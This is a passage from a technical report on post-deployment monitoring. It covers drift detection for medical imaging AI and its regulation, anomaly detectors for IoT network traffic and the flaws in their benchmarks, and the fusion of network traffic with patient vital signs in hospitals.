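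A more serious problem is that few missed bleeds trigger a warning. Based on the same figures, the monitor would lower the radiologist's confidence for only about 19% of the bleeds the product missed, leave it unchanged for about 59%, and raise it for the remaining 22%. The hospital could lower the threshold to catch more, but this would also increase needless reviews.

The accuracy gains also assume that radiologists would correct every error in the scans they reviewed. Some of these bleeds are hard for people to see too, so the real gains would probably be smaller. A radiologist who reads every scan would also find some of the missed bleeds without a warning.

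### Watching for drift without labels

EMM needs five new networks for every medical task. It takes less effort to monitor whether the scans and the product's answers still look as they did when the product was known to work. This can warn of drift, for instance after a hospital replaces its scanners, but it cannot identify a wrong answer on a particular scan.

*CheXstray*, an early system of this kind from Microsoft and Stanford, monitored a model that looked for ten findings on chest X-rays, including pneumonia. Soin and colleagues used X-rays from a Spanish hospital, with the scans from 2013 as the baseline and those from 2014 as a simulated stream of new patients. Each day, the system compared the previous 30 days with the baseline, using three kinds of information:

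- data stored with the image, such as the patient's age, the viewing angle and the machine's settings
- the image's appearance, as summarised by an autoencoder's short code
- the probabilities the model gave for each finding.

For a quantity such as age, the system used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

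Here F₁(x) is the share of baseline cases at or below x, and F₂(x) is the same share for recent cases. If 30% of baseline patients were 50 or younger but 45% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.15. For categories such as sex, the system used a chi-squared test, which compares the number of cases in each category with the number expected from the baseline.

These comparisons have different scales and fluctuate by different amounts, so the system standardised each one before adding them up:

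drift = sum of wᵢ × (mᵢ − average of mᵢ) / standard deviation of mᵢ

The symbol mᵢ is one comparison on the latest 30 days, and its average and standard deviation come from the baseline period. The weight wᵢ is larger for comparisons that tracked the model's accuracy more closely in past data. CheXstray therefore needs labelled scans to set the weights, but no new labels while it runs. CheXstray reverses the sign and calls the result *concordance*, so a fall in concordance means more drift.

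The researchers then deliberately introduced problems. The model had trained only on X-rays taken from the front or back. When they added side views to the stream, its AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and concordance fell to about −4. With only side views, the AUC fell to about 0.75 and concordance to about −8. In another test, they replaced ordinary scans with ones that had been difficult for the model. Concordance again fell along with accuracy, but the test was favourable because they had also used difficult scans to set the weights.

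These changes were large and sudden. Without them, the model stayed accurate throughout 2014, so the study does not show how well CheXstray detects gradual, natural drift. The researchers suspect that careful curation had made the data unusually uniform.

### What a drift alarm shows about accuracy

A drift alarm is evidence that the scans, the patients or the model's answers have changed, but it does not show that the model has become less accurate. When Soin and colleagues added X-rays of children to the stream, concordance fell sharply but accuracy fell much less, apparently because pneumonia looks similar enough in children and adults. They still considered the alarm useful because regulators do not usually clear such models for children.

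The absence of an alarm does not show that the model is still accurate either. CheXstray can detect changes in the images but not in how the images relate to patients' outcomes. Soin and colleagues give the example of a model that uses chest X-rays to predict deaths from COVID-19. As treatment improves, patients with the same X-ray become less likely to die, so the model's predictions become wrong. Its inputs and outputs may look the same, so the error would show up only when the predictions are compared with patients' outcomes.

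Frequent testing adds false alarms. A hospital that tests one quantity every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, can expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. With 20 quantities, it can expect 365. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for replacing informal checks with statistically sound monitoring. CheXstray reduces the problem by combining its comparisons into one score, but someone still has to decide how far the score must fall to trigger an investigation.

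*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that methods based on changes in the data raise false alarms when a change does no harm, and that many need the model's training data after deployment. It presents D3M, a monitor that looks for a loss of performance instead. The paper proves that D3M can detect harmful changes under certain assumptions about how the data change, but a hospital without labels may be unable to check those assumptions.

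Averaging across many hospitals can also hide drift at one of them. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, simulated a network of hospitals that used the same model to predict how breast cancer would respond to treatment. Giving each hospital its own monitor improved the F1 score for drift detection, which combines precision and recall, by 1.4% to 10.3% compared with monitoring all the predictions together. When hospitals had no baseline of their own, the best method scored 74.3%, so it still made many errors.

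Fang and colleagues suggest that EMM could also help here by tracking how often its five networks agree with the product from week to week. A fall in agreement would be more direct evidence of a problem than a change in patients' ages, because it involves the diagnosis itself. But the networks can drift too, so a fall would not show whether the product or the monitor had become less accurate. If new scanners affected the product and all five networks in the same way, agreement might not fall at all.

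Monitoring is still far behind these proposals. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulated feasibility study, describes hospitals that rely on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports. The Mayo Clinic has released 17 of its own algorithms into its radiology practice since 2019. It can inspect these models fully because it built them, but *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clinic increased its focus on monitoring them only recently and found little published experience to draw on.

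A hospital can at least keep the records that monitoring requires. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform that first runs each model in *silent mode*, processing real scans without showing clinicians the results. The platform logs every input and output, the model's version and how clinicians responded. If a drift alarm sounds, staff can use such logs to see what changed and choose recent scans for radiologists to label. Staff can then use the labels to check whether accuracy has fallen.

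### What regulators require after a product is sold

In the US, makers of medical devices must already handle complaints, analyse feedback and deal with faulty products, but the FDA has not yet added a general duty to monitor the accuracy of AI products. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that "manufacturers should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. FDA guidance is not binding, and this guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

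The FDA's request for comments on measuring real-world performance covered six areas, according to *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. One area was what should trigger closer checks and how companies should respond. In August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on products that generate text or other content. It includes questions about monitoring after sale, but the FDA states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy change. Katten, a law firm, notes that companies might also have to monitor the general-purpose model a product is built on. That could be difficult if another company controls the model and can change it.

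The medical device industry opposes new monitoring rules that would apply to every product. AdvaMed, a trade group, called existing quality rules "robust mechanisms" and warned against duplicating them, MedTech Dive reports. The existing rules give companies a way to act on errors that someone notices, but they work less well for errors that nobody complains about, such as a bleed that both the product and the radiologist miss. Fang and colleagues want regulators to consider making monitoring a condition of deployment, so that vendors share the work with hospitals. They also suggest that the American College of Radiology could include monitoring when it accredits hospitals' AI programmes.

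Monitoring is of limited use if a company cannot fix the problems it finds. In 2022, Soin and colleagues worried that the need for new FDA approval could discourage companies from updating their models, or even from looking for flaws. US law now lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* that describes future changes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective.

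The EU already requires more active monitoring. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, manufacturers must systematically collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety for as long as it is in use. Software that informs diagnosis normally falls into a risk class that also requires safety reports at least every two years, or every year in the higher classes. These rules apply to medical devices in general and do not prescribe a test for drift.

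The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties specific to AI. It classes most AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk and requires their providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout each product's life. Hospitals must monitor each product according to its instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. A month later, the Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements and relying mainly on medical device law.

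## Learning the normal network traffic of connected devices

The owner of a connected device often cannot see or change its software, but can record the data it sends. That data passes through a router or switch, where a monitor can learn the device's usual traffic pattern and warn when it changes.

Learning a device's normal traffic works better for a thermostat than for a laptop. A laptop's traffic depends on what its user runs that day, whereas a thermostat does a few things over and over. In *N-BaIoT*, Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues (2018) argue that single-purpose devices use fewer and often simpler network protocols than PCs, so their traffic varies less and an attack stands out more. In *DÏoT*, Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018) point out two difficulties: many devices send so little data that their normal behaviour takes time to learn, and there are thousands of types of device.

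### What a monitor can measure in encrypted traffic

Data crosses a network in small units called *packets*. Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its size, timing or the addresses of the sender and recipient. The *port*, a number that identifies the program or service the packet is for, usually stays visible too.

A single packet is rarely informative. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, give the example of a request to open a connection, which could be routine or could be one of millions sent to overwhelm a server. Each time a packet arrives, their system therefore summarises the recent traffic around it. N-BaIoT, from the same university, uses the same 23 statistics:

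| What the monitor measures | Statistics | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Size of outgoing packets | Average and spread | 8 |
| Number of outgoing packets | Count | 4 |
| Gaps between outgoing packets | Average, spread and count | 3 |
| Sizes of outgoing and incoming packets together | Four measures that combine the two streams | 8 |

Both systems calculate these statistics over five periods, from the last tenth of a second to the last minute, which gives 115 numbers per packet. Some cover everything the sender has sent, and others cover only its exchanges with one address. Contact with an unfamiliar server therefore looks different from routine contact with the manufacturer's server, even if the packets are the same size.

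Storing every recent packet would take too much memory for a cheap router, so Kitsune keeps running averages in which older packets count for less. For each stream of packets it stores a total weight w and a weighted sum S. When a packet of size x arrives t seconds after the previous one, it updates both:

w = old w × 2^(−λt) + 1

S = old S × 2^(−λt) + x

average size = S / w

The constant λ sets how quickly a packet loses weight as it ages. If λ is 1, the weight halves every second. If a device sends a packet of 100 bytes and, one second later, another of 400 bytes, the total weight w is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the weighted sum S is 50 + 400 = 450. The running average is therefore 300 bytes, whereas an ordinary average would be 250. A third stored number, the weighted sum of squares, is used to calculate the spread.

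### Scoring traffic with an autoencoder

Both systems pass these statistics to autoencoders trained on normal traffic, which rebuild unfamiliar traffic badly. N-BaIoT squeezes the 115 numbers down to about 29 before expanding them again. If x is the original list of numbers and x′ is the rebuilt one, the usual measure of the error is the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √(mean of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

The table gives invented figures for a thermostat. The four statistics, each on a scale from 0 to 1, are average packet size, packet rate, average gap between packets and number of addresses contacted.

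| Situation | Original | Rebuilt | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.32, 0.18, 0.47, 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Software update | 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.40, 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Malware scanning for other devices | 0.10, 0.90, 0.05, 0.80 | 0.28, 0.35, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the differences are 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. Their squares average 0.00045, and the square root of that is about 0.02.

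The threshold comes from normal traffic that the autoencoder did not train on. Meidan and colleagues measure the squared error on this traffic and set the threshold at the average plus one standard deviation. If the average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01, the threshold is 0.03. The malware sets off the alarm, but so does the software update, unless the training data included one. Raising the threshold to 0.15 would prevent that false alarm, but the monitor would miss any attack that disturbed the traffic no more than an update does.

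Kitsune's simplest rule sets the alarm threshold by multiplying the largest error seen during training by a sensitivity factor, so a single odd packet in training can raise the threshold permanently. Mirsky and colleagues also suggest fitting a probability distribution to the normal errors and raising an alarm only when an error is very improbable.

### N-BaIoT and Kitsune

N-BaIoT was built to detect *botnets*, groups of infected devices that an attacker controls remotely. The researchers bought nine commercial devices: two doorbells, a thermostat, a baby monitor, four security cameras and a webcam. They infected all nine with BASHLITE and seven of them with Mirai, two common types of malware that get in through default passwords. Each device had its own autoencoder, trained on traffic recorded just after installation, including rare events such as restarts.

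When the system judged packets one at a time, it wrongly flagged about 5% to 7% of normal ones, so Meidan and colleagues had it take a majority vote over the most recent packets. For each device, they chose the shortest run of packets that gave no false alarms on normal traffic reserved for tuning, which was 20 packets for the thermostat and 82 for one of the doorbells. They report that with voting, the system detected every attack, in 174 milliseconds on average, with a false-positive rate of 0.7%. Three older anomaly detectors had rates between 2.6% and 8.6%.

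The baby monitor caused the most false alarms even though it supplied the most training data. It had an intercom, motion detection and several other sensors, so there were more kinds of normal behaviour to learn. The researchers suggest that organisations could refuse to connect devices whose traffic is too unpredictable. *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2024) describes a later method that uses the same recordings but accumulates evidence from successive packets until there is enough for a decision.

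Kitsune had to run on simple routers, so it learns from each packet once and then discards it. It sorts the traffic statistics into groups that tend to rise and fall together and gives each group a small autoencoder, because a single large one would be slow. A final autoencoder takes the errors of all the others as input. It learns which errors normally rise together, so it can also detect when they stop doing so.

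Dividing the work among 35 autoencoders raised the processing speed on one core of a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, from about 1,000 to 5,400 packets a second. The surveillance cameras in the tests sent 195 to 350 packets a second on average, so one core could process the traffic from at least 15 of them.

Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune against nine attacks, eight of them on a network of surveillance cameras. In one, the attacker spliced a wiretap into a cable. The wiretap need not add malicious packets, but it changes the timing of ordinary ones. Kitsune detected it better than a slower statistical method that could use all the training data at once.

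The researchers compared detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1% per packet. At that rate, a detector monitoring a camera that sends 300 packets a second would wrongly flag a packet about every three seconds. Anyone using such a detector would have to combine the flags into fewer alarms, as N-BaIoT does.

Both systems treat their training traffic as free of attacks. Mirsky and colleagues recommend also running a conventional detector for known attacks, in case an attacker is already on the network.

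### DÏoT: one model for each type of device

DÏoT, a system for homes and small offices, has one model for each type of device, so identical smart plugs in different homes share a model. It uses a neural network that predicts the next packet, much as a language model predicts the next word, instead of an autoencoder. The system turns each packet into a symbol based on seven properties, including its direction, its size and the time since the previous packet. The network then estimates how likely each symbol is, given the 20 before it. The system counts a packet as unusual if its probability is below 1%, and raises an alarm when more than half of 250 consecutive packets are unusual.

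Homes can train a shared model without pooling their recordings, through a method called *federated learning*. The gateway that connects each home to the internet trains a copy of the model on local traffic and sends only the resulting weights to a central service. The service averages them:

shared model = sum of (sᵢ / s) × Wᵢ

Wᵢ stands for the weights from gateway i, sᵢ for the number of examples it trained on, and s for the total number of examples. A home with more data has more influence. In tests on two smart plugs, the model stopped raising false alarms after just under 25 hours of traffic, or about 2.5 hours from each of ten homes.

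Nguyen and colleagues simulated training across separate homes by dividing one dataset among up to 15 gateways. With 15 gateways, the detection rate fell from 95.6% to 94.1%, still with no false alarms. Real homes would probably differ more from each other than portions of one dataset do, so the detection rate could fall further.

To test detection, the researchers infected five devices with Mirai. The table shows the results at each stage of an infection.

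| What Mirai was doing | Packets per second | Share of 250-packet windows flagged | Average time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for orders | 0.05 | 33.3% | 68 minutes |
| Preparing to infect the device | 427 | 100% | 0.5 seconds |
| Installing itself | 721 | 93.5% | 0.3 seconds |
| Scanning for other devices | 753 | 100% | 0.2 seconds |
| Flooding a target with traffic | 1,413 | 89.0% | 0.1 seconds |

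The system could raise an alarm before the malware was installed, since it needed 223 of the roughly 900 packets that Mirai exchanged while preparing. Missing 11% of the windows during a flood matters little, because there are more than five windows every second. But the headline detection rate of 95.6% is the average of the four active stages, and including the waiting stage would lower it to 83%. An infected device waiting for orders takes 83 minutes to send a window of 250 packets, and two-thirds of these windows trigger no alarm, so it could remain undetected for hours.

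The test for false alarms was more realistic, using 14 devices that people operated in their own homes for a week. DÏoT raised no false alarms, while a single model covering every type of device would have raised about eight a day. This is good evidence for using a separate model for each type. One week without false alarms does not show that the rate is zero, because a system that averaged three a week would still have none in about one week in 20. The researchers also trained and tested the models on different parts of the same week, so the result does not show how well a model works after devices receive software updates.

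### Letting the manufacturer declare what is normal

A monitor would not need to learn where a device connects if the manufacturer published a description of the network access the device needs. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) sets out a way to do this, known as MUD, for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. According to *RFC 8520 on Manufacturer Usage Descriptions Released*, a post announcing the specification, the description can name the web domain of a cloud service or use general terms such as "same-manufacturer" for other devices of the same make. The owner's network can then block all other access.

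MUD needs no training period and does not depend on the device being uninfected when monitoring starts. If a thermostat may contact only its manufacturer's servers, malware on it cannot flood somebody else's website with traffic. But the rules do not stop an attack that goes through a permitted server, and they are of little use if the manufacturer writes them too broadly or never writes them. An anomaly detector complements MUD because it could still detect a change in the volume or timing of permitted traffic.

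*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a detector for networks without MUD that automatically disconnects a device when its traffic looks abnormal. An earlier design collected its statistics from network switches that followed a MUD profile. The new detector learns from traffic generated by a program on the device, which imitates seven common kinds of activity, such as looking up a web address or checking the time. The training data is clean, but the detector may treat the device's real traffic as abnormal if the program did not imitate it. A false alarm also does more harm here because it disconnects a working device.

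### Why high published accuracies can mislead

In 2010, the security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson published an influential critique of machine learning for intrusion detection. Arp and colleagues list a "semantic gap" among the problems it identified. A detector reports that traffic is unusual, as it might for the thermostat's software update, but the operator needs to know whether the traffic is harmful. Arp and colleagues also cite the critique to argue that real traffic varies so much that a threshold chosen on test data may perform quite differently in use.

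Arp and colleagues then showed that a high score can mean little. They took Kitsune's recording of a Mirai infection, which covers 119 minutes on a network of nine connected devices and three PCs, and compared Kitsune with a rule that only counts packets. The rule uses the *quartiles* of the normal counts, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters. It raises an alarm when the number of packets in the last ten seconds falls below the lower quartile or rises above the upper one by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. If the quartiles were 100 and 140 packets, the normal range would run from 40 to 200.

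| Detector | AUC | Attack packets caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Caught with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The attack in the recording was so conspicuous that counting packets was enough to find it. All normal activity also appears to stop when the attack begins, after 74 minutes, which suggests that someone may have merged separate recordings. Arp and colleagues tested only this recording, and they do not conclude that packet counting would catch Mirai on a real network or that Kitsune cannot detect other attacks. The wiretap would be a fairer test of Kitsune's more elaborate statistics because it affects the timing of packets more than their number.

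The same doubt applies to N-BaIoT. Its ten attacks scan, send junk data or flood targets, all of which produce a lot of traffic. Meidan and colleagues compared their autoencoders with other learning methods but not with a simple packet count. Their 100% detection rate therefore shows that the system detects high-traffic attacks. DÏoT's results suggest that attacks producing little traffic are much harder to detect.

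### Faults in the benchmarks

Most researchers use public datasets rather than infecting their own devices, and many of these datasets contain errors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, reports that dataset creators commonly label traffic as an attack based on its timing and the addresses involved, which can mislabel harmless traffic that happens to match. The survey also reports wrong timestamps, unexplained gaps and statistics that were zero throughout, and notes that most datasets come with no discussion of their limitations.

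One of the most widely used datasets is CIC-IDS2017, a recording of staged attacks. Researchers have found systematic errors in how it groups packets into connections and labels them, and shown that these errors substantially change detectors' scores. Corrected versions exist, but *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) shows that they still contain few examples of some attacks. Removing duplicates and contradictory labels left 1.4 million harmless connections but only 104 attacks on websites, 32 of which went into each test set. Each missed attack therefore lowers the detection rate for these attacks by about three percentage points. Two other types of attack had so few examples that the study left them out.

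Labelling is also a problem for encrypted traffic. Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK*, examined 13 public datasets used to identify encrypted traffic, for example by the website it comes from. Some datasets gave every connection in a recording the same label, without evidence that the label applied to each one. Others left out relevant connections because their addresses did not match a list. When Huang and Yang put such connections back into their own test data, accuracy averaged across the categories fell by up to 42.87 percentage points. Their study is not about attacks, but a system like DÏoT has to identify a device from its traffic before it can choose a model.

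A dataset can become outdated even if its labels are correct. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) notes that networks change quickly, so a recording describes only the period in which it was made. The survey *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) explains that privacy limits how fully researchers can label recordings of real traffic. MAWIFlow, for example, covers real traffic from 2011 to 2021 but lacks complete labels. Researchers therefore often have to choose between realistic traffic and reliable labels.

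### Moving a detector to another network

A detector can do well on a carefully built dataset and still fail on other networks. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small classifiers on traffic from an industrial test network. The classifiers had an F1 score of about 0.97 on new examples from that network. Without retraining, they scored between 0.18 and 0.28 on a second network and between 0.09 and 0.13 on a third.

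A rule that flagged all traffic as an attack would score about 0.19 on the second network and 0.14 on the third, because attacks made up 10.6% and 7.3% of their traffic. Only two of the four models scored higher than this on the second network, and none did on the third.

The models had learned shortcuts. Earlier research had found that a classifier could do well on a popular benchmark using only the destination port, so Hakim and colleagues replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories. The models then relied on these categories, and the most important feature for one model was the absence of a destination port. The port was missing from 40.5% of the attack traffic on the first network, but only 0.42% on the second and 0.09% on the third.

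The choice of test sample can also hide the problem. When the researchers used a sample in which attacks were much more common, the same models scored between 0.39 and 0.53 on the third network, which made it look easier than the second. This happened because precision depends on the base rate of attacks. At the natural rate, only 5% to 7% of the alarms on the third network were real.

The comparison was harsh in some respects. The three datasets share so few features that the models could use only ports, protocols and a few control flags, without packet sizes or timing, and the third dataset lacked the flags too. But richer data may not be enough to make models work across datasets. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) used two different datasets, training models on each and testing them on the other. The model that did best on the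 dataset it was trained on did much worse on the other, whichever dataset was used for training.

Hakim and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Verkerken and colleagues in which models trained without attack labels also lost much of their performance on other datasets. Such anomaly detectors do not learn what particular attacks look like, but they do learn what normal traffic looks like, and that also differs between networks.

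Attackers can also try to make their traffic look harmless. Hakim and colleagues altered 100 test cases to fool the four models. Two fell from about 95% accuracy to 6%, while the other two kept roughly half of their accuracy. The researchers changed the numbers the models received, whereas a real attacker can make only changes that leave the attack working. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* points out this difference. The 6% figure may therefore overstate the danger, although an attacker could still send traffic slowly enough to resemble a device waiting for commands.

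### Learning on the network to be protected

The failures on other networks are a strong argument against buying a detector trained elsewhere and leaving it unchanged. They are less relevant to N-BaIoT, which learns from the device it will monitor. DÏoT falls in between because it shares models between homes, but only among devices of the same type. Meidan and colleagues left for future work the question of whether a model trained on one device works on an identical one in another organisation.

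A classifier can also learn from local examples. Hakim and colleagues gave their models labelled traffic from the second network and tested them on a separate part of it. With about 14,800 examples, the best model's F1 score rose from 0.17 to 0.64. Another reached 0.59 with about 3,000 examples but fell to 0.43 with 14,800, and a third never improved. Even 0.64 is far below the 0.97 the models achieved on the original network. The difficulty is getting the labels, because few owners have thousands of recorded attacks on their own network. Computing power is not an obstacle, since each model takes up less than 8 kilobytes.

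Anomaly detectors avoid this problem, but they must be retrained when a device's behaviour changes, and an attacker could be active during the retraining. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that a detector could train continuously but skip any packet that looks abnormal. This would keep many attacks out of the baseline. It could also exclude new behaviour that follows a legitimate software update, so someone would still have to indicate which updates were genuine.

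## Monitoring medical devices in hospitals and on patients

Connected infusion pumps, patient monitors and wearables, together called the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT), need outside monitoring more than most devices do. Many keep few or no detailed logs, according to *Edge-Based Anomaly Detection for IoMT* (2026), a University of Washington master's thesis. After a suspicious event, the device may hold no record of what happened.

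Medical equipment also stays in service for years, often with known security flaws. Hodson (2026), in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices*, reports that hospitals take 491 days on average to apply a critical security update. Security teams are short of staff, and clinicians put off updates that might disrupt their work. The figure comes from an announcement by Siemens Healthineers, which is developing a tool to speed up patching and so benefits if the problem looks large.

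Hospitals also relax some security controls on purpose. In *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven says that ward workstations stay logged in for a whole shift. Many hospitals have "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician open a record immediately, with checks made afterwards. Routine activity on a ward may therefore include behaviour that would be alarming in a bank.

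### Responding to an alarm without harming the patient

When security software disconnects an office laptop by mistake, it usually does no worse than annoy the user, but disconnecting a bedside monitor could stop a patient's readings from reaching the nurses' station. The monitor might still sound an alarm beside the bed, but nobody elsewhere would receive it.

The right response to a security flaw in a medical device depends on how staff use the device. In January 2025 the FDA warned of security flaws in the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor made in China. *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) advises hospitals that use the monitor only at the bedside to unplug its network cable, switch off any wireless connection and keep using it. If a patient's care depends on remote viewing, it advises staff to stop using the monitor and find another.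 The FDA also told staff to check whether the displayed vital signs matched the patient's condition.

In its advisory *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends removing the monitors from the network. Hospitals that cannot do so should block the outside addresses the monitors try to contact. CISA also reminds them to analyse the effects of any defensive measure before taking it. The table lists the main options from least to most disruptive.

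| Response | What it achieves | Risk to care |
|---|---|---|
| Record the traffic and alert staff | Preserves evidence | An attack can continue in the meantime |
| Compare the readings with the patient | Exposes false readings | Takes staff time |
| Block one outside address | Stops data going to that address and files coming from it | Small, unless the address has a role in care |
| Restrict the device to a few approved connections | Limits the spread of an attack | The rules may omit a server the device needs |
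| Disconnect the network but keep the device running | Stops attacks over the network | Remote viewing and alarms stop |
| Replace the device | Removes the suspect device | Care is interrupted if there is no spare |

A monitoring system could safely take the first step by itself. It could also block an address automatically if the hospital had already confirmed that no treatment depended on that address. The later steps need someone who knows what the device is doing for the patient, so an alarm should reach clinical staff as well as the security team.

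### Illness, sensor fault or attack

When a patient's oxygen reading drops from 97% to 82%, the patient may be short of oxygen, the probe may have slipped off a finger, or someone may have altered the data. A nurse who misjudges the cause could miss an emergency or give unnecessary treatment.

Pastore, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Fusion*, argue that the usual detectors each have too little information to identify the cause of an anomaly. When readings stop, a network detector can't distinguish an attack from a flat battery. A model that monitors vital signs can misclassify a failed sensor as a heart problem.

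Comparing a patient's readings with each other and with network traffic can help show why an oxygen reading has dropped. A real drop in oxygen will often come with changes in heart rate or breathing, whereas a slipped probe may affect only one reading. Unusual traffic at the same time makes an attack more likely. But an attacker who controlled the monitor could alter the readings before it sent them, and the traffic might look normal. The surest check is to examine the patient or take the measurement again with a separate instrument.

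### Combining network traffic with vital signs

Pastore and colleagues built a system that uses both kinds of evidence. One part classifies each network *flow*, a series of packets between two addresses, as normal or as one of five types of attack. It uses XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs are 29 statistics, such as the packet rate and the gaps between packets. The researchers left out the names of protocols so that the model could not use them as a shortcut. The model's output gives a security score:

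security score = 1 − probability that the traffic is normal

The other part is an autoencoder trained on seven vital signs, including heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. It examines six hours of readings at a time, with one value every 15 minutes, and its average rebuilding error becomes a clinical score between 0 and 1. A separate *sensor health* score, also between 0 and 1, falls when values are missing, implausible or unstable. The system multiplies the two:

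adjusted clinical score = clinical score × sensor health

A clinical score of 0.8 stays at 0.8 if the sensor health is 1 but falls to 0.2 if the sensor health is 0.25. This makes a loose probe less likely to cause a clinical alarm. It could also lower the score during a real emergency, since a patient in distress may well dislodge a probe.

A final model combines the evidence, including the rebuilding error for each vital sign. In the most accurate configuration, it outputs "Critical" if the probability of that state exceeds 0.82. Otherwise, it outputs "High-Risk" if the probability of that state exceeds 0.15, and "Stable" if it does not.

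The alert therefore indicates severity, although the system's stated purpose is to identify the most plausible cause. In the researchers' illustrations, a network attack while the patient's vital signs are normal and abnormal vital signs on a normal network are both rated "High-Risk". Staff could check which inputs raised the score. For example, when the researchers corrupted a temperature signal, most of the reconstruction error came from temperature, which would help staff find the faulty sensor. But Pastore and colleagues did not measure how often such clues lead to the right cause.

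### What the test data could show

Researchers staged the attacks against connected devices in a laboratory testbed. The vital signs came from MIMIC-IV, a database of real intensive-care patients, and Pastore and colleagues created the sensor faults in software. Because the patients had no connection to the laboratory devices, the data contain no attack that changed a patient's readings, which is the kind a hospital would most want the system to recognise.

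The severity labels are also weak evidence about illness, because the researchers assigned them by rule and no clinician reviewed them. A six-hour period counted as critical if, for instance, the patient needed a ventilator or had a mean arterial pressure below 60. It counted as high-risk if the heart rate exceeded 130 or oxygen saturation fell below 90%. Several of these rules use the same vital signs the system receives as inputs, so a high score may partly mean the system has relearned the rules.

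The abstract reports an accuracy of 99.76%, while the results give 99.85% for the most accurate configuration. More importantly, two tables disagree on how often the system fails to label critical cases as critical. One implies about 29 failures per 1,000 critical cases, and the other gives fewer than one. Most errors were between neighbouring levels, so a missed critical case would usually still get a high-risk alert.

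In the fault test, the autoencoder's error rose as more sensors failed, but fell again once more than half had failed, because heavily corrupted signals became simple enough to rebuild. An almost complete failure could therefore look less abnormal than a partial one. Pastore and colleagues conclude that the system also needs other indicators of sensor faults.

The system takes about 85 milliseconds to produce a result, which the researchers describe as suitable for near real-time use, though they have not yet tested it on low-power hardware. The vital signs arrive only every 15 minutes, so the wait between readings would cause far more delay than the computation.

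### Traffic detectors built for medical networks

The attack traffic in that study comes from CICIoMT2024, a dataset that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded on a testbed of smart home devices, wearables and medical sensors. Some attacks use general internet protocols, while others use MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol common on connected devices. Pastore and colleagues merged the dataset's 51 labels into six categories. The table shows how well their traffic classifier performed on each category.

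| Traffic | Test flows | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Floods from many machines (DDoS) | 1,494,156 | 99.99% |
| Floods from a single source (DoS) | 558,803 | 99.94% |
| Scanning for devices and weaknesses | 31,118 | 97.7% |
| Spoofing, or posing as another device | 4,814 | 84.7% |
| Malformed messages | 1,539 | 82.0% |
| Normal | 57,820 | 99.5% |

The classifier's overall accuracy of 99.91% mostly reflects its success with floods, which make up 95.6% of the test. Floods can disrupt care by cutting off data, but a simple packet count may be enough to detect them, as it was for the Mirai recording that Arp and colleagues examined. The classifier did worse on spoofing, which can put an attacker between a device and its server. The test has no category for falsified readings.

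Only 2.7% of the test flows were normal, whereas nearly all traffic on a working hospital network would be normal. The classifier wrongly flagged about 0.5% of normal flows as attacks. At that rate, if 1 flow in 10,000 were an attack, only about 2% of alarms would be real.

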